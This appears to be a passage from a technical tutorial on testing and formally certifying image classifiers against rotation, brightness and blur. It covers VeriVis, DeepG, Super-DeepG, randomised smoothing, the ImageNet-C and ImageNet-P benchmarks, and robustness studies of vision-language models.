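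The repaired classifier needs new tests because it may have memorized the pictures it failed on. If it misread one sign at 6.5 degrees and was retrained on that picture, passing at 6.5 degrees is no evidence that it will pass at 7 degrees or on another sign. The new tests should use different signs and parameter values within the same range. They should also include the other metamorphic relations and unaltered pictures, since retraining that improves results on dark signs may worsen them elsewhere.

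Retesting only the old failures would also make the repair look better than it is. Some of those signs were near a class boundary, and a network retrained on the original data with a new random seed would get some of them right by luck and fail on others. The developers can measure this effect by training a second network without the added failures and testing it and the repaired network on the same new signs. If they instead test each version on a separate set of signs, they need about 1,500 per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 7.5% to 5%.

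## Proving that no setting in a range changes the prediction

Even a search that rotates a sign in half-degree steps can miss an error that occurs only at 6.7 degrees. A certificate is a proof that the prediction on one image is the same for every parameter value in a stated range, including values that a search would skip.

The proof doesn't cover the next photograph, even one taken a moment later from three metres closer. A certificate for rotations up to 8 degrees doesn't cover a rotation of 8.1 degrees, or one of 5 degrees combined with a darker picture. In Pei and colleagues' terms, a certificate shows that the classifier is locally safe on one image, which is much weaker than showing that it is globally safe.

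To prove that no setting in a range changes the prediction, a tester can run the classifier on every image the range can produce. If there are too many images to run, the tester can instead calculate limits on the classifier's scores that hold for all of them.

### Running every possible image

A range of rotation angles contains infinitely many values but produces only finitely many follow-up images. Pixels have whole-number positions and values, so many slightly different angles produce exactly the same image. VeriVis, a tool by Pei and colleagues, generates each distinct image once and runs the classifier on all of them. This either proves that no angle in the range changes the prediction or finds an image for which the prediction changes.

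Whole-number brightness offsets from −255 to 255 give 511 images, and offsets from −20 to 20 give only 41. Gains between 0.5 and 2 give at most 32,512 different images, because a slightly different gain changes the image only if at least one pixel value rounds differently. An averaging blur gives one image for each kernel width.

Rotation with nearest-neighbour interpolation takes more work:

1. For each position in the new picture, VeriVis follows the source position as the angle changes. The source position moves along a circle around the centre.
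2. It records every angle at which the source position crosses the halfway line between two pixels, because the program copies a different pixel from there on.
3. It merges the angles for all positions into one sorted list.
4. It tests one rotated picture for each distinct result.

For the position 15 pixels to the right of the centre, the source position moves vertically by 15 sin θ pixels. It crosses the first halfway line when

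$$15\sin\theta = 0.5,$$

which is at 1.91 degrees, and the next at 5.74 degrees. Within 8 degrees in either direction, this position therefore copies only five different pixels. Other positions switch at other angles, so the list grows quickly with the size of the picture. The contents of the picture don't matter, so one list serves every picture of the same size.

For rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction, the paper's introduction gives at most 95,496 angles for an image 299 pixels wide, but a table in the paper gives that number for 224 pixels and 225,552 for 299. The table is probably right, since a rough count of the crossings gives about 95,600 for 224 pixels and 227,000 for 299. The number of angles grows with the cube of the image's width and in proportion to the range of rotation, so a 32-pixel-wide image of a sign rotated by up to 8 degrees has only about 1,100 distinct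 versions.

The results date from 2017 and concern networks that were well known at the time. These are the averages over ten photographs for one of them, VGG-19, which takes 224-pixel images:

| Change | Range | Distinct settings | Settings that changed the prediction | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness offset | −100 to 100 | 200 | 42 | 5 seconds |
| Averaging blur | widths 2 to 10 | 9 | 2.5 | 1.4 seconds |
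| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees | 95,496 | 25,308 | 12 minutes |

Pei and colleagues also report verifying 31.7% of images on average. That figure matches MobileNet's average across four changes to 100,000 images: median smoothing, mirroring, and two operations that replace each pixel with the darkest or lightest value nearby. The four changes do not include brightness or rotation. MobileNet classified 70.7% of the unaltered images correctly.

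For brightness, VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a gradient search. This comparison favours a method that lists every violation, so the advantage would be smaller for a tester who needs only one. In one example, nearly every averaging blur wider than 6 pixels changed the prediction, but the brightness offsets that changed it followed no obvious pattern. A tester who tries only the two ends of a brightness range can therefore miss failures in the middle.

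When several changes are combined, the numbers of settings multiply. The 41 offsets and 1,100 rotations for the small sign give about 45,000 images. VGG-19 took 5.9 milliseconds per image in large batches, so checking them all would take less than five minutes per photograph. Adding nine blur widths and the option of no blur raises the time to about 45 minutes.

### Why smoother rotation defeats the count

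VeriVis can list the rotated images only because nearest-neighbour interpolation copies whole pixels. If a source position moves from a pixel with the value 40 to a neighbour with the value 200 as the angle changes, nearest-neighbour interpolation switches from 40 to 200 at one angle, whereas bilinear interpolation passes through all the values in between. With bilinear interpolation, even a tiny range of angles therefore gives infinitely many images.

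If the program rounds the results to whole numbers, the number of images is finite again. But this one position now changes 160 times instead of once, and the angles at which it changes depend on the picture. The tester would need a new and much longer list for every photograph.

### Enclosing each pixel between two lines

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe a tool called DeepG that does not list the images. It calculates a region that is certain to contain all of them. For each pixel value p, it finds two straight-line functions of the angle such that

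$$\underline{a}\,\theta+\underline{b}\;\le\;p(\theta)\;\le\;\overline{a}\,\theta+\overline{b}\quad\text{for every }\theta\text{ in the range.}$$

Their worked example is one pixel of a handwritten digit, with values from 0 to 1 and angles from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees). DeepG first computes the pixel's value at a few random angles:

| Angle in radians | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
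| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| First lower line, 1.07 − 0.9θ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Corrected line, 0.97 − 0.9θ | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The first line stays as close as possible to the sampled values on average without rising above any of them. It isn't yet a valid lower bound for the angles between the samples, because at an angle of 0 it gives 1.07, and no pixel value exceeds 1.

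DeepG therefore calculates how far the line could rise above the pixel's true value anywhere in the range. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, here a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel and the line can change. If the gap in the middle of an interval of width w is r, the gap anywhere in that interval is at least

$$r-\frac{Lw}{2}.$$

Suppose the pixel's value is 0.02 above the line in the middle of a 1-degree interval, and the gap can change by at most 0.1 per degree. Between the middle and either end, the gap could shrink by 0.05, so the line might be up to 0.03 too high. Cutting the interval into ten parts limits the shrinkage from the middle of each part to 0.005. DeepG keeps dividing the part with the largest possible error until its estimate is within a chosen tolerance.

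In the digit example, DeepG computes a largest error of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02. It lowers the line by their sum, 0.10, which gives the last row of the table. It finds the upper line in the same way.

A constant lower bound would be simpler, but it would have to be 0.44 or less at every angle, while the corrected line is still at 0.88 when the angle is 0.1. DeepG also splits wide ranges, because a pixel's value follows a straight line more closely over 1 degree than over 30. It then certifies the full range only if the proof succeeds for every part.

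### From pixel bounds to class scores

The next step is to pass the enclosure to a network verifier, a program that calculates how far the class scores can vary. It carries the bounds through the network one layer at a time. If $\underline{f_c}$ is the lower limit for the correct class c and $\overline{f_i}$ the upper limit for another class i, the proof succeeds when

$$\min_{i\ne c}\left(\underline{f_c}-\overline{f_i}\right)>0.$$

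If the condition fails, the classifier may still be right at every angle, because the enclosure also contains images that no rotation can produce and the bounds usually get looser at each layer.

A two-pixel example shows how a loose enclosure can ruin a proof. Suppose that rotating a sign by up to 2 degrees darkens two pixels together, each from 0.6 to 0.4, and that the lead of "50 km/h" over "80 km/h" is

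$$p_1-p_2+0.1.$$

The true lead is 0.1 at every angle, because the two pixels are always equal. With constant bounds, the verifier must allow for a first pixel of 0.4 and a second of 0.6, which gives a lead of −0.1, so the proof fails. With linear bounds, both pixels are 0.6 − 0.1θ, so the angle cancels and the proof succeeds for the same classifier.

In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) bound each pixel by two line segments instead of one, to follow its curve more closely. On 50 handwritten digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, single lines certified 20% of the images and two segments certified 48%. Both runs used the same network and verifier, so only the enclosure had changed. A certified rate is therefore a minimum, and the true share of images with a stable prediction may be much higher.

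### Faster proofs

DeepG is slow, which limits it to small images. Cohen and colleagues, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, published a faster version called Super-DeepG in April 2026. They want to verify networks that detect runways as an aircraft lands.

DeepG runs an optimisation program for each pixel to find the first line. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best line must touch at least one sampled value, so Super-DeepG can use a formula to find the best line through each sample and keep the best of those. They found that ten samples were enough.

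They also changed the correction step. DeepG has to look at its latest result before it decides where to divide the range next. Super-DeepG makes all the divisions in advance, at equal widths. To match DeepG's precision with a tolerance ε, the number of parts N must satisfy

$$N\ge\frac{L\,|\overline{\theta}-\underline{\theta}|}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Since no part has to wait for another, a graphics processor can work on all the pixels and parts at the same time.

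The largest speed-up was 526 times, for handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, where the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.40. Some of the gain comes from the hardware, because this compares a graphics processor with an ordinary 20-core processor. DeepG's times also vary widely between experiments. Cohen and colleagues measured 2,390 seconds per image for CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 10 degrees, while Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) had measured 78 seconds for the same range in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*. DeepG certified 65% of 100 images in both cases.

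These are Super-DeepG's results on networks that nobody had trained specially for such proofs:

| Images | Rotation up to | Correct before rotation | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 30 degrees | 98% | 98% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 degrees | 74% | 65% | 1.90 |
| TinyImageNet | 5 degrees | 59% | 18% | 3.73 |

An image counts as "certified" if the network provably classifies it correctly at every angle in the range. The tester therefore needs labels, and the certified column cannot exceed the one before it. Each row covers 100 images. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and DeepG could not handle it. The networks are small by current standards, with four to seven layers.

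Super-DeepG certified every digit that the network classified correctly. On TinyImageNet, it certified 18 of the 59 correctly classified images, and the classifier may or may not be stable on the other 41.

Splitting the range more finely helped more than tightening the bounds. When the digits' range was split into 6-degree parts, the method of Batten and colleagues certified 91% of the images and Super-DeepG certified 86%. With 1-degree parts, Super-DeepG certified 98% and took 0.40 seconds per image. The published time for Batten and colleagues' method is 28.3 seconds per image, but that method ran without a graphics processor.

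### Training a network for proof

Yang and colleagues took the opposite approach to precision. Their verifier uses constant bounds for each pixel, which are loose, but it can check very many tiny parts of the range. It is fast enough to run while the network is still learning. In each training step, it picks a random setting c and adds a penalty for the worst scores that its bounds allow close to that setting:

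$$\kappa\,\ell\big(f(T(x;c)),y\big)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(\hat f(T(x;[c-\nu,\,c+\nu])),y\big).$$

Here ℓ is the loss, y is the correct class, $\hat f$ is the worst-case scores and ν is half the width of the small range. The weight κ balances ordinary accuracy against provability.

A network trained in this way recognised 99.1% of 10,000 handwritten digits, and the verifier certified 94.2% of them for rotations up to 30 degrees, taking less than half a millisecond per image. The fast verifier did badly on networks without this training. Cohen and colleagues could not get it to certify more than 23% of CIFAR-10 images at 10 degrees, however finely they split the range, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

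The training may reduce accuracy on harder images. On TinyImageNet, one of the specially trained networks classified 26.0% of the unaltered images correctly, and the verifier certified 13.1% for rotations up to 5 degrees. The ordinary network in the table above classified 59% correctly, and 18% were certified. The comparison is only suggestive, because the networks differ in other ways and one figure comes from 10,000 images and the other from 100.

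Yang and colleagues also tested a network that steers a car, for camera images rotated by up to 2 degrees:

| Training | Average steering error | Average width of the certified range of angles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.07 degrees | 180 degrees |
| With dropout | 4.85 degrees | 178 degrees |
| For provability | 5.36 degrees | 5.43 degrees |

Dropout, a standard technique, randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The first proof established nothing, because a certified range of 180 degrees includes every steering angle the network could output. It isn't evidence that a slight tilt of the camera makes the ordinary network steer at random.

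### Brightness and blur

Brightness is the simplest change to bound because an offset or gain makes each pixel value a straight-line function of the parameter. The bounds are exact until a pixel clips. For example, a pixel at 230 reaches 255 at an offset of 25 and stays there. For offsets b from 0 to 40, the best straight-line lower bound connecting the two endpoints is 230 + 0.625b, which is about 9 too low at b = 25. Splitting the range at 25 makes the bounds exact for this pixel, but other pixels clip at different offsets.

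The tester can also represent the clipping exactly, as an extra layer in front of the network:

$$\min(255,v)=255-\max(0,\,255-v).$$

Many networks already use the operation max(0, ·), so their verifiers can handle it. For brightness alone, running all 41 offsets is still easier. Bounds are more useful for combinations with rotation. Yang and colleagues certified 92.6% of handwritten digits for a combination of rotation up to 5 degrees, 5% changes in size and contrast, and a brightness offset of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. That offset is about 2.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a far narrower range than ±20.

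Blur is harder because the weights in a kernel usually don't follow a straight line as the blur gets wider. Brückner and Lomuscio, in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, define kernels for averaging blur, camera shake and sharpening that do change linearly with their strength. A simple kernel of this kind is

$$K(t)=(1-t)\,K_0+t\,K_1,$$

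where $K_0$ leaves the picture unchanged and $K_1$ blurs it fully. For the white gap between two dark strokes discussed earlier, with a full blur 3 pixels wide, the middle pixel is 255 − 170t and each neighbour is 85t. The blur then becomes a linear layer in front of the network, with t as its input. Brückner and Lomuscio certified networks on several standard benchmarks where an existing method could not certify anything.

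A tester who uses a mixed kernel has to check that it describes the right blur. With a wide $K_1$, a strength of 0.5 gives a sharp picture with a faint blurred copy over it. A lens half as far out of focus gives a narrower blur instead. A certificate for every t from 0 to 1 therefore doesn't cover every blur width up to the maximum.

*veriFIRE* (2026) describes another solution, for a wildfire detector. The sensor's manufacturer supplied a nonlinear blur formula that the verifier could not use directly, so the developers trained a second network to approximate it. This network takes four numbers (two position offsets, the blur's spread and the target's intensity) and produces a 5-by-5-pixel patch. The verifier checks this network and the detector as one combined network. The proof therefore applies to the approximation, and the developers argue that its error is negligible compared with the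 sensor's noise. Adding a proven limit on that error to the patch would make the argument more rigorous.

Earlier verifiers handled blur and independent pixel noise separately, but real pictures can be both blurred and noisy. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* introduces VeriDou, a tool that covers both at once.

### Randomised smoothing

The bounding methods need the network's internal numbers and become slow or imprecise as networks grow. Randomised smoothing avoids these problems by building a new classifier around the original. The new classifier makes many randomly altered copies of each photograph, runs the original network on every copy and outputs the most frequent class. If someone slightly brightens the photograph first, the altered copies are mostly similar to those made from the unbrightened photograph, so the most frequent class is unlikely to change.

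For brightness offsets without clipping, there is an exact limit. Suppose the random offsets follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the most frequent class has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. The prediction then stays the same for any further offset smaller than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 20 and p = 0.9, the limit is 25.6, enough to cover the range from −20 to 20.

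The tester can't calculate p exactly, so they have to estimate it from a sample. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%, and Yang and colleagues warn that the certificate may wrongly declare a range safe. It also applies only to the new classifier, so the original network can still fail at an offset in the range.

The new classifier is also slow, since it may need up to 10,000 runs of the network for each image. At 1 millisecond per run, classifying one sign could take 10 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres. Running the copies in batches would shorten the delay.

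Proofs are harder for rotation than for brightness. Brightness offsets of 3 and 5 add up to an offset of 8, but rotating a picture by 3 degrees and then by 5 resamples it twice, which gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 8 degrees. A proof for rotation has to allow for this difference. Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), a method from 2021, adapts smoothing to different image changes.

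### Dividing the work between proofs and tests

A proof needs the same relation and range as a test, so it cannot correct a badly chosen range. If the tester required the prediction "keep right" to stay the same through a quarter turn, a certificate would guarantee the wrong answer at 90 degrees. A proof also covers only the image processing it models, so a proof for digital rotation with black corners doesn't cover a tilted camera.

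Tests work on any model that accepts an image, however large. Pei and colleagues tested five commercial image-recognition services without access to their networks. Tests are also better for finding failures, because a violation gives developers an image to inspect, while a failed proof often leaves them with only a negative number.

It therefore makes sense to test first and attempt proofs only for the images that pass. Suppose a tester rotates 100 labelled signs by up to 8 degrees. The search finds a wrong prediction for 6 of them, the verifier certifies 71, and 23 remain undecided. The classifier then reads between 71% and 94% of these signs correctly at every angle in the range. A more thorough search can lower the 94%, and a finer split of the range or a tighter enclosure can raise the 71%. If the test uses nearest-neighbour interpolation on 32-pixel images, each undecided sign has only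 about 1,100 distinct versions, and running the classifier on all of them settles whether it misreads any.

The certificates also leave uncertainty about new signs. If the 100 photographs show different signs chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such signs that the verifier could certify is about 61% to 79%.

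## What accuracy and corruption benchmarks add

A labelled test set lets the tester check whether a stable prediction is correct by comparing it with a recorded class. Metamorphic tests and proofs of stability cannot show this.

A labelled test set can also contain pictures that nobody could make by editing the others. A follow-up image has the same sign, background and damage as its source, so rotating, brightening and blurring cannot produce a sign half covered by snow if no source photograph shows one. Labelled sets also have gaps, such as the lack of night pictures in the German benchmark.

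Corruption benchmarks combine labels with controlled changes. They consist of altered copies of labelled images, and researchers measure a classifier's accuracy on the copies.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known benchmark of this kind. It applies 15 changes to the ImageNet validation photographs:

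| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

ImageNet-C applies 15 changes to each photograph at five severity levels, which gives 75 altered versions. It has no rotations, shifts or partly covered objects, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out. Gaussian blur is one of four extra changes that developers can use while still adjusting a model.

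Some changes are harder to cope with than others. Fog, for example, hides objects more than extra brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate for change c at severity s, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a classifier's error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 changes. In 2019, ResNet50 had an mCE of 76.7%. It made 57% as many mistakes as AlexNet on brightened pictures and 75% as many on pictures with defocus blur.

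A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it makes few mistakes on any picture. These invented error rates for one change illustrate the problem:

| | Unaltered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | 5% | 8% | 12% | 18% | 25% | 37% |
| Reference classifier | 30% | 32% | 35% | 39% | 44% | 50% |

The new classifier's corruption error is 100/200, or 50%. But its error rate rises much more steeply with severity. The relative corruption error measures this by subtracting the error on unaltered images at every level:

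$$\frac{100-5\times5}{200-5\times30}=150\%.$$

ResNet50's relative mCE was 105.0%, so the corruptions reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that ResNet's improvement over AlexNet on corrupted images came mostly from higher accuracy overall.

### Flip probability

ImageNet-P, from the same paper, measures the stability of predictions. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames in which one of ten changes builds up gradually. The changes include brightness, motion blur and rotation. For m sequences of n frames, the flip probability is

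$$\text{FP}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j^{(i)})\ne f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big].$$

This is a violation rate for a metamorphic relation in which each frame is the source image for the next, so it needs no labels. (For noise, where the frames do not build on each other, the formula compares every frame with the original.)

Comparing neighbouring frames can give a different result from comparing each frame with the original. Suppose a sign rotates over 31 frames and the prediction changes from "50 km/h" to "80 km/h" at frame 13, then stays there. The flip probability is 1/30, or 3.3%, although 19 of the 30 follow-up images, or 63%, have a different prediction from the original. If the prediction instead alternates between the two classes at every frame, the flip probability is 100%, but only half of the follow-up images differ from the original. Flip probability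 is therefore the better measure of flicker in a car's video, while comparison with the original is better for a camera that a garage has mounted at a fixed tilt.

In one 2019 result, ResNet-18 changed its prediction in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames as the picture gradually changed size. Stability and accuracy did not always improve together. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, lowered the mCE of the VGG-19 network from 88.9% to 81.6% but made its predictions less stable on ImageNet-P.

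### Fixed severities and chosen ranges

Everyone who uses ImageNet-C tests the same changes at the same strengths. This makes results comparable and prevents researchers from picking settings that favor their own model. However, the severity levels have no connection to any particular use or to the limits of what people tolerate, as Hu and colleagues found. The brightness change only adds light, so a sign classifier that fails at dusk can still score well on brightness.

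The mCE also gives every change the same weight. A classifier with a corruption error of 40% for brightness and 80% for the other 14 changes has an mCE of 77.3%. One with 80% for all 15 has an mCE of 80%, only slightly higher, although it makes twice as many mistakes on brightened pictures. These averages are a poor basis for choosing between the two classifiers for a car whose camera is often pointed at low sun but is never behind frosted glass. Arif and colleagues add that fixed benchmarks treat even a complex change such as fog as a single unit, so users can't adjust its parts or control how it combines with other changes.

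The tests in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Their ranges suit underwater robots, with the small rotations described earlier and sideways shifts of at most 3% of the image. But the researchers kept only photographs that BLIP had classified correctly, to find new failures rather than existing ones. This selection makes BLIP's accuracy on the 30 original images 100%, and the violation rate doesn't measure how often BLIP is right underwater.

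### Brightness and blur in recent models

ImageNet-C scores from 2019 are now mainly of historical interest. For ordinary classifiers, Baek and colleagues published a more recent guide in 2025, a set of photographs taken under real lighting. Much of the newer work on digitally altered images tests vision-language models, which are given an image and a question and reply in words.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 such models with openly available weights. They applied 42 changes at three severities each and seven changes that are simply on or off. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which depend heavily on the picture, and 532 harder ones from MMMU-Pro, which require more reasoning. On unaltered MMBench pictures, the nine models in the main comparison got 85% to 91% of the answers right. These are their average drops in accuracy,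 in percentage points:

| Change | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur, lowest severity | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Conversion to grey | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Left-right mirroring | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |

The strongest darkening lowered accuracy on MMBench by only 1.6 points, or about 14 questions out of 869. Glass blur, which imitates a frosted window by displacing nearby pixels, lowered it five times as much at its lowest severity. Glass blur was also more harmful at low severity than at medium or high severity, so testing only the strongest setting would underestimate its effect.

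On MMBench, only three of the 42 graded changes lowered accuracy more at their highest severity than the upside-down flip did: upsampling, elastic distortion and zoom blur. Strong rotation, motion blur, defocus blur and Gaussian blur therefore each lowered accuracy by less than the flip's average of 10.3 points. Upsampling and elastic distortion caused the largest drops, up to 34 points for one model. Saxena and colleagues suspect that resampling disturbs the small patches into which these models divide a picture. If they are right, the controls for resampling described earlier also matter for rotation tests on vision-language models.

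Some of these drops may overstate the models' mistakes, because Saxena and colleagues score each altered picture against the original answer. Mirroring a picture changes the correct answer to a question about which object is on the left, and inverting its colours changes the answer to a question about the colour of a car. A model that describes the altered picture correctly is then marked wrong.

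The smaller drops on MMMU-Pro are weak evidence of robust vision, because the models could often answer without the picture. Removing it lowered their scores by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues therefore also divide each drop by the number of points the picture adds. By this measure, the upside-down flip removes 22% of the picture's benefit on MMBench. One small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored slightly higher on MMMU-Pro with altered pictures than with the originals, on average over all the changes.

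They also report an mCE, but with a different reference model for each set of questions. Qwen3-VL-30B's 62.9% on MMBench is relative to Gemma-3-12B's errors, so it can't be compared with ResNet50's 76.7%.

Higher accuracy after an image is changed isn't always an improvement. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with 19 changes at five severities and found that mild changes can raise accuracy through unstable switches from wrong answers to right ones, like the 15 corrected signs in the earlier example of a thousand darkened photographs. The study deliberately used images on which predictions respond to the changes, so such switches are probably rarer in ordinary pictures.

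Results for one model may not apply to another that looks similar. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of 84 versions of CLIP found that sensitivity to blur depends strongly on the design of the image encoder.

### Whether models recognise rotated images

Recent studies of rotation mostly test whether models understand the rotation itself. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, gave models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. The table gives the share of rotated copies that two commercial models recognised:

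| Pictures | Rotation | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 99.0% | 85.3% |
| Sketches of objects | 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 84.8% | 73.2% |
| Characters from 50 scripts | 10 to 90 degrees | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Printed English letters | 10 to 90 degrees | 53.4% | 78.6% |
| Handwritten English letters | 10 to 90 degrees | 39.1% | 37.0% |

The models did much worse on letters than on photographs, although the different rotation angles may explain part of the gap. The digits on a speed-limit sign are more like the letters than the photographs. When the second picture showed something else, both models usually said so. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered "no" to almost everything. On printed letters it recognised 0.2% of the rotated copies and rejected all the different letters, for an accuracy of 50.1%, about the same as guessing.

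In *RotBench*, GPT-4o correctly identified the orientation of 99% of upright pictures and 93% of upside-down ones, but only 69% of those rotated by 90 degrees and 19% of those rotated by 270 degrees. People averaged above 97% on a subset of 50 images. Further training helped a model identify upside-down pictures, but each gain at 90 degrees came with a loss at 270.

A model can do badly on either test and still read a tilted sign correctly. Qiu and colleagues found that models were better at telling whether two pictures contained the same object than whether one was a rotated copy of the other. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) separates the two abilities more directly. Models could recognise text in a picture turned by 180 degrees, but given only the original, they failed to predict how it would read after the turn.

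The most relevant evidence on small tilts comes from Qiu and colleagues, who found that the image-processing parts of four models produce similar internal representations of a character at rotations up to 30 degrees and less similar ones beyond that. The car's 8-degree rotation is well within this range, but average similarity doesn't rule out a failure at one angle. The companies behind GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro have since released stronger models, so the figures in the table describe an earlier generation.

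### From altered images to new photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined whether classifiers that cope well with digital changes also cope with new photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Some conditions used altered images, and others used unaltered photographs from new sources such as ImageNetV2, which was collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

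Models that do well on the original test set usually do well on new photographs too. For ordinary ImageNet models, accuracy on the original set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model exceeds this prediction. If β(a) is the accuracy on new photographs that ordinary models with an original accuracy of a typically reach, the effective robustness is

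$$\rho=\text{accuracy on new photographs}-\beta(a).$$

If sign classifiers with 95% accuracy on daytime test images typically reach 80% on images taken at dusk, one that reaches 83% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on digital corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a collection of new photographs. Differences on corrupted images therefore account for about 6% of the variation on the new photographs (0.24 squared). Brightness and Gaussian blur predicted performance on new photograph collections better than many other changes did. But training on these two changes did not make models substantially more robust on the new collections, so the better prediction probably has another cause.

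Training on larger and more varied datasets helped most consistently, but only modestly. The best model trained this way reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, while a network trained on 300 million images gained no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues report that Djolonga and colleagues reached broadly the same conclusions at about the same time, using 40 models.

One exception was training with AugMix and DeepAugment, digital methods that did not help on Baek and colleagues' camera pictures but gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Another came from a test by Taori and colleagues that comes close to a metamorphic test with natural changes. They ran models on short stretches of video and counted the worst prediction among neighbouring frames that look alike to people. Models trained to withstand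 deliberate pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of the two video collections. But their accuracy on the worst frames was 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models without the training, because they were less accurate overall.

### Stable predictions and correct predictions

A violation rate would be more useful if it could also predict accuracy, because it needs no labels. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, looked for such a link in 150 ImageNet models. They rotated images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which avoids interpolation, and separately removed the colour. They scored each pair of images by effective invariance:

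$$\text{EI}=\begin{cases}\sqrt{p\,p'} & \text{if the predicted class stays the same,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where p and p′ are the highest class scores before and after the change. If "50 km/h" falls from 0.93 to 0.71, EI is 0.81. If the class changes, EI is 0 however high the scores are.

Models with a higher average EI were also more accurate on all the ImageNet test sets, which included sketches, blurred pictures and artistic renditions. The paper's text gives correlations above 0.84 for rotation, while a caption gives a minimum of 0.915. The link also held for 90 CIFAR-10 models, and for a single model across the altered versions of ImageNet in ImageNet-C, where the correlations were above 0.93. A tester could therefore measure EI and accuracy on several labelled sets, fit a line, and use it to estimate accuracy on unlabelled pictures taken at dusk.

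Such an estimate could still be badly wrong. The classifier that always answers "50 km/h" would have a perfect EI if its score were always 1. The correlation holds among models trained to be accurate, so it can't be relied on for a model with a defect that none of them had. Deng and colleagues also warn that networks built to ignore rotation may not follow the trend. The plain share of unchanged predictions, which most metamorphic tests report, correlated less strongly than EI with accuracy on the harder test sets.

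These results are consistent with those of Taori and colleagues. Deng and colleagues correlate stability with accuracy, so a model that is better overall can score well on both. Taori and colleagues first remove the part of accuracy on new photographs that ordinary test accuracy predicts, which leaves little for corruption scores to explain. A low violation rate may therefore indicate a good classifier but add little to what its test accuracy already shows.

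The link may also be weaker for vision-language models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites a benchmark with 14 changes and seven sets of questions on which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated. The benchmark does not use EI to measure robustness, so this result is a reason for caution but not a failed replication.

### Training on the tested changes

Developers can improve a benchmark score by training on the changes the benchmark applies. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this for ImageNet-C and ask researchers to state whether they have done it. They cite earlier work in which networks fine-tuned on one type of blur did not learn to handle other types. A good score on that type would overstate how well the network handles blur in general.

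Deng and colleagues compared 14 ResNet50 networks trained with strong digital changes or deliberate pixel changes and three trained on more photographs. The 14 followed the usual trend between stability and accuracy on two test sets, but departed from it on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that an earlier ResNet50 had misclassified. The three trained on more photographs stayed on the trend there, but with so few networks the comparison is suggestive at best.

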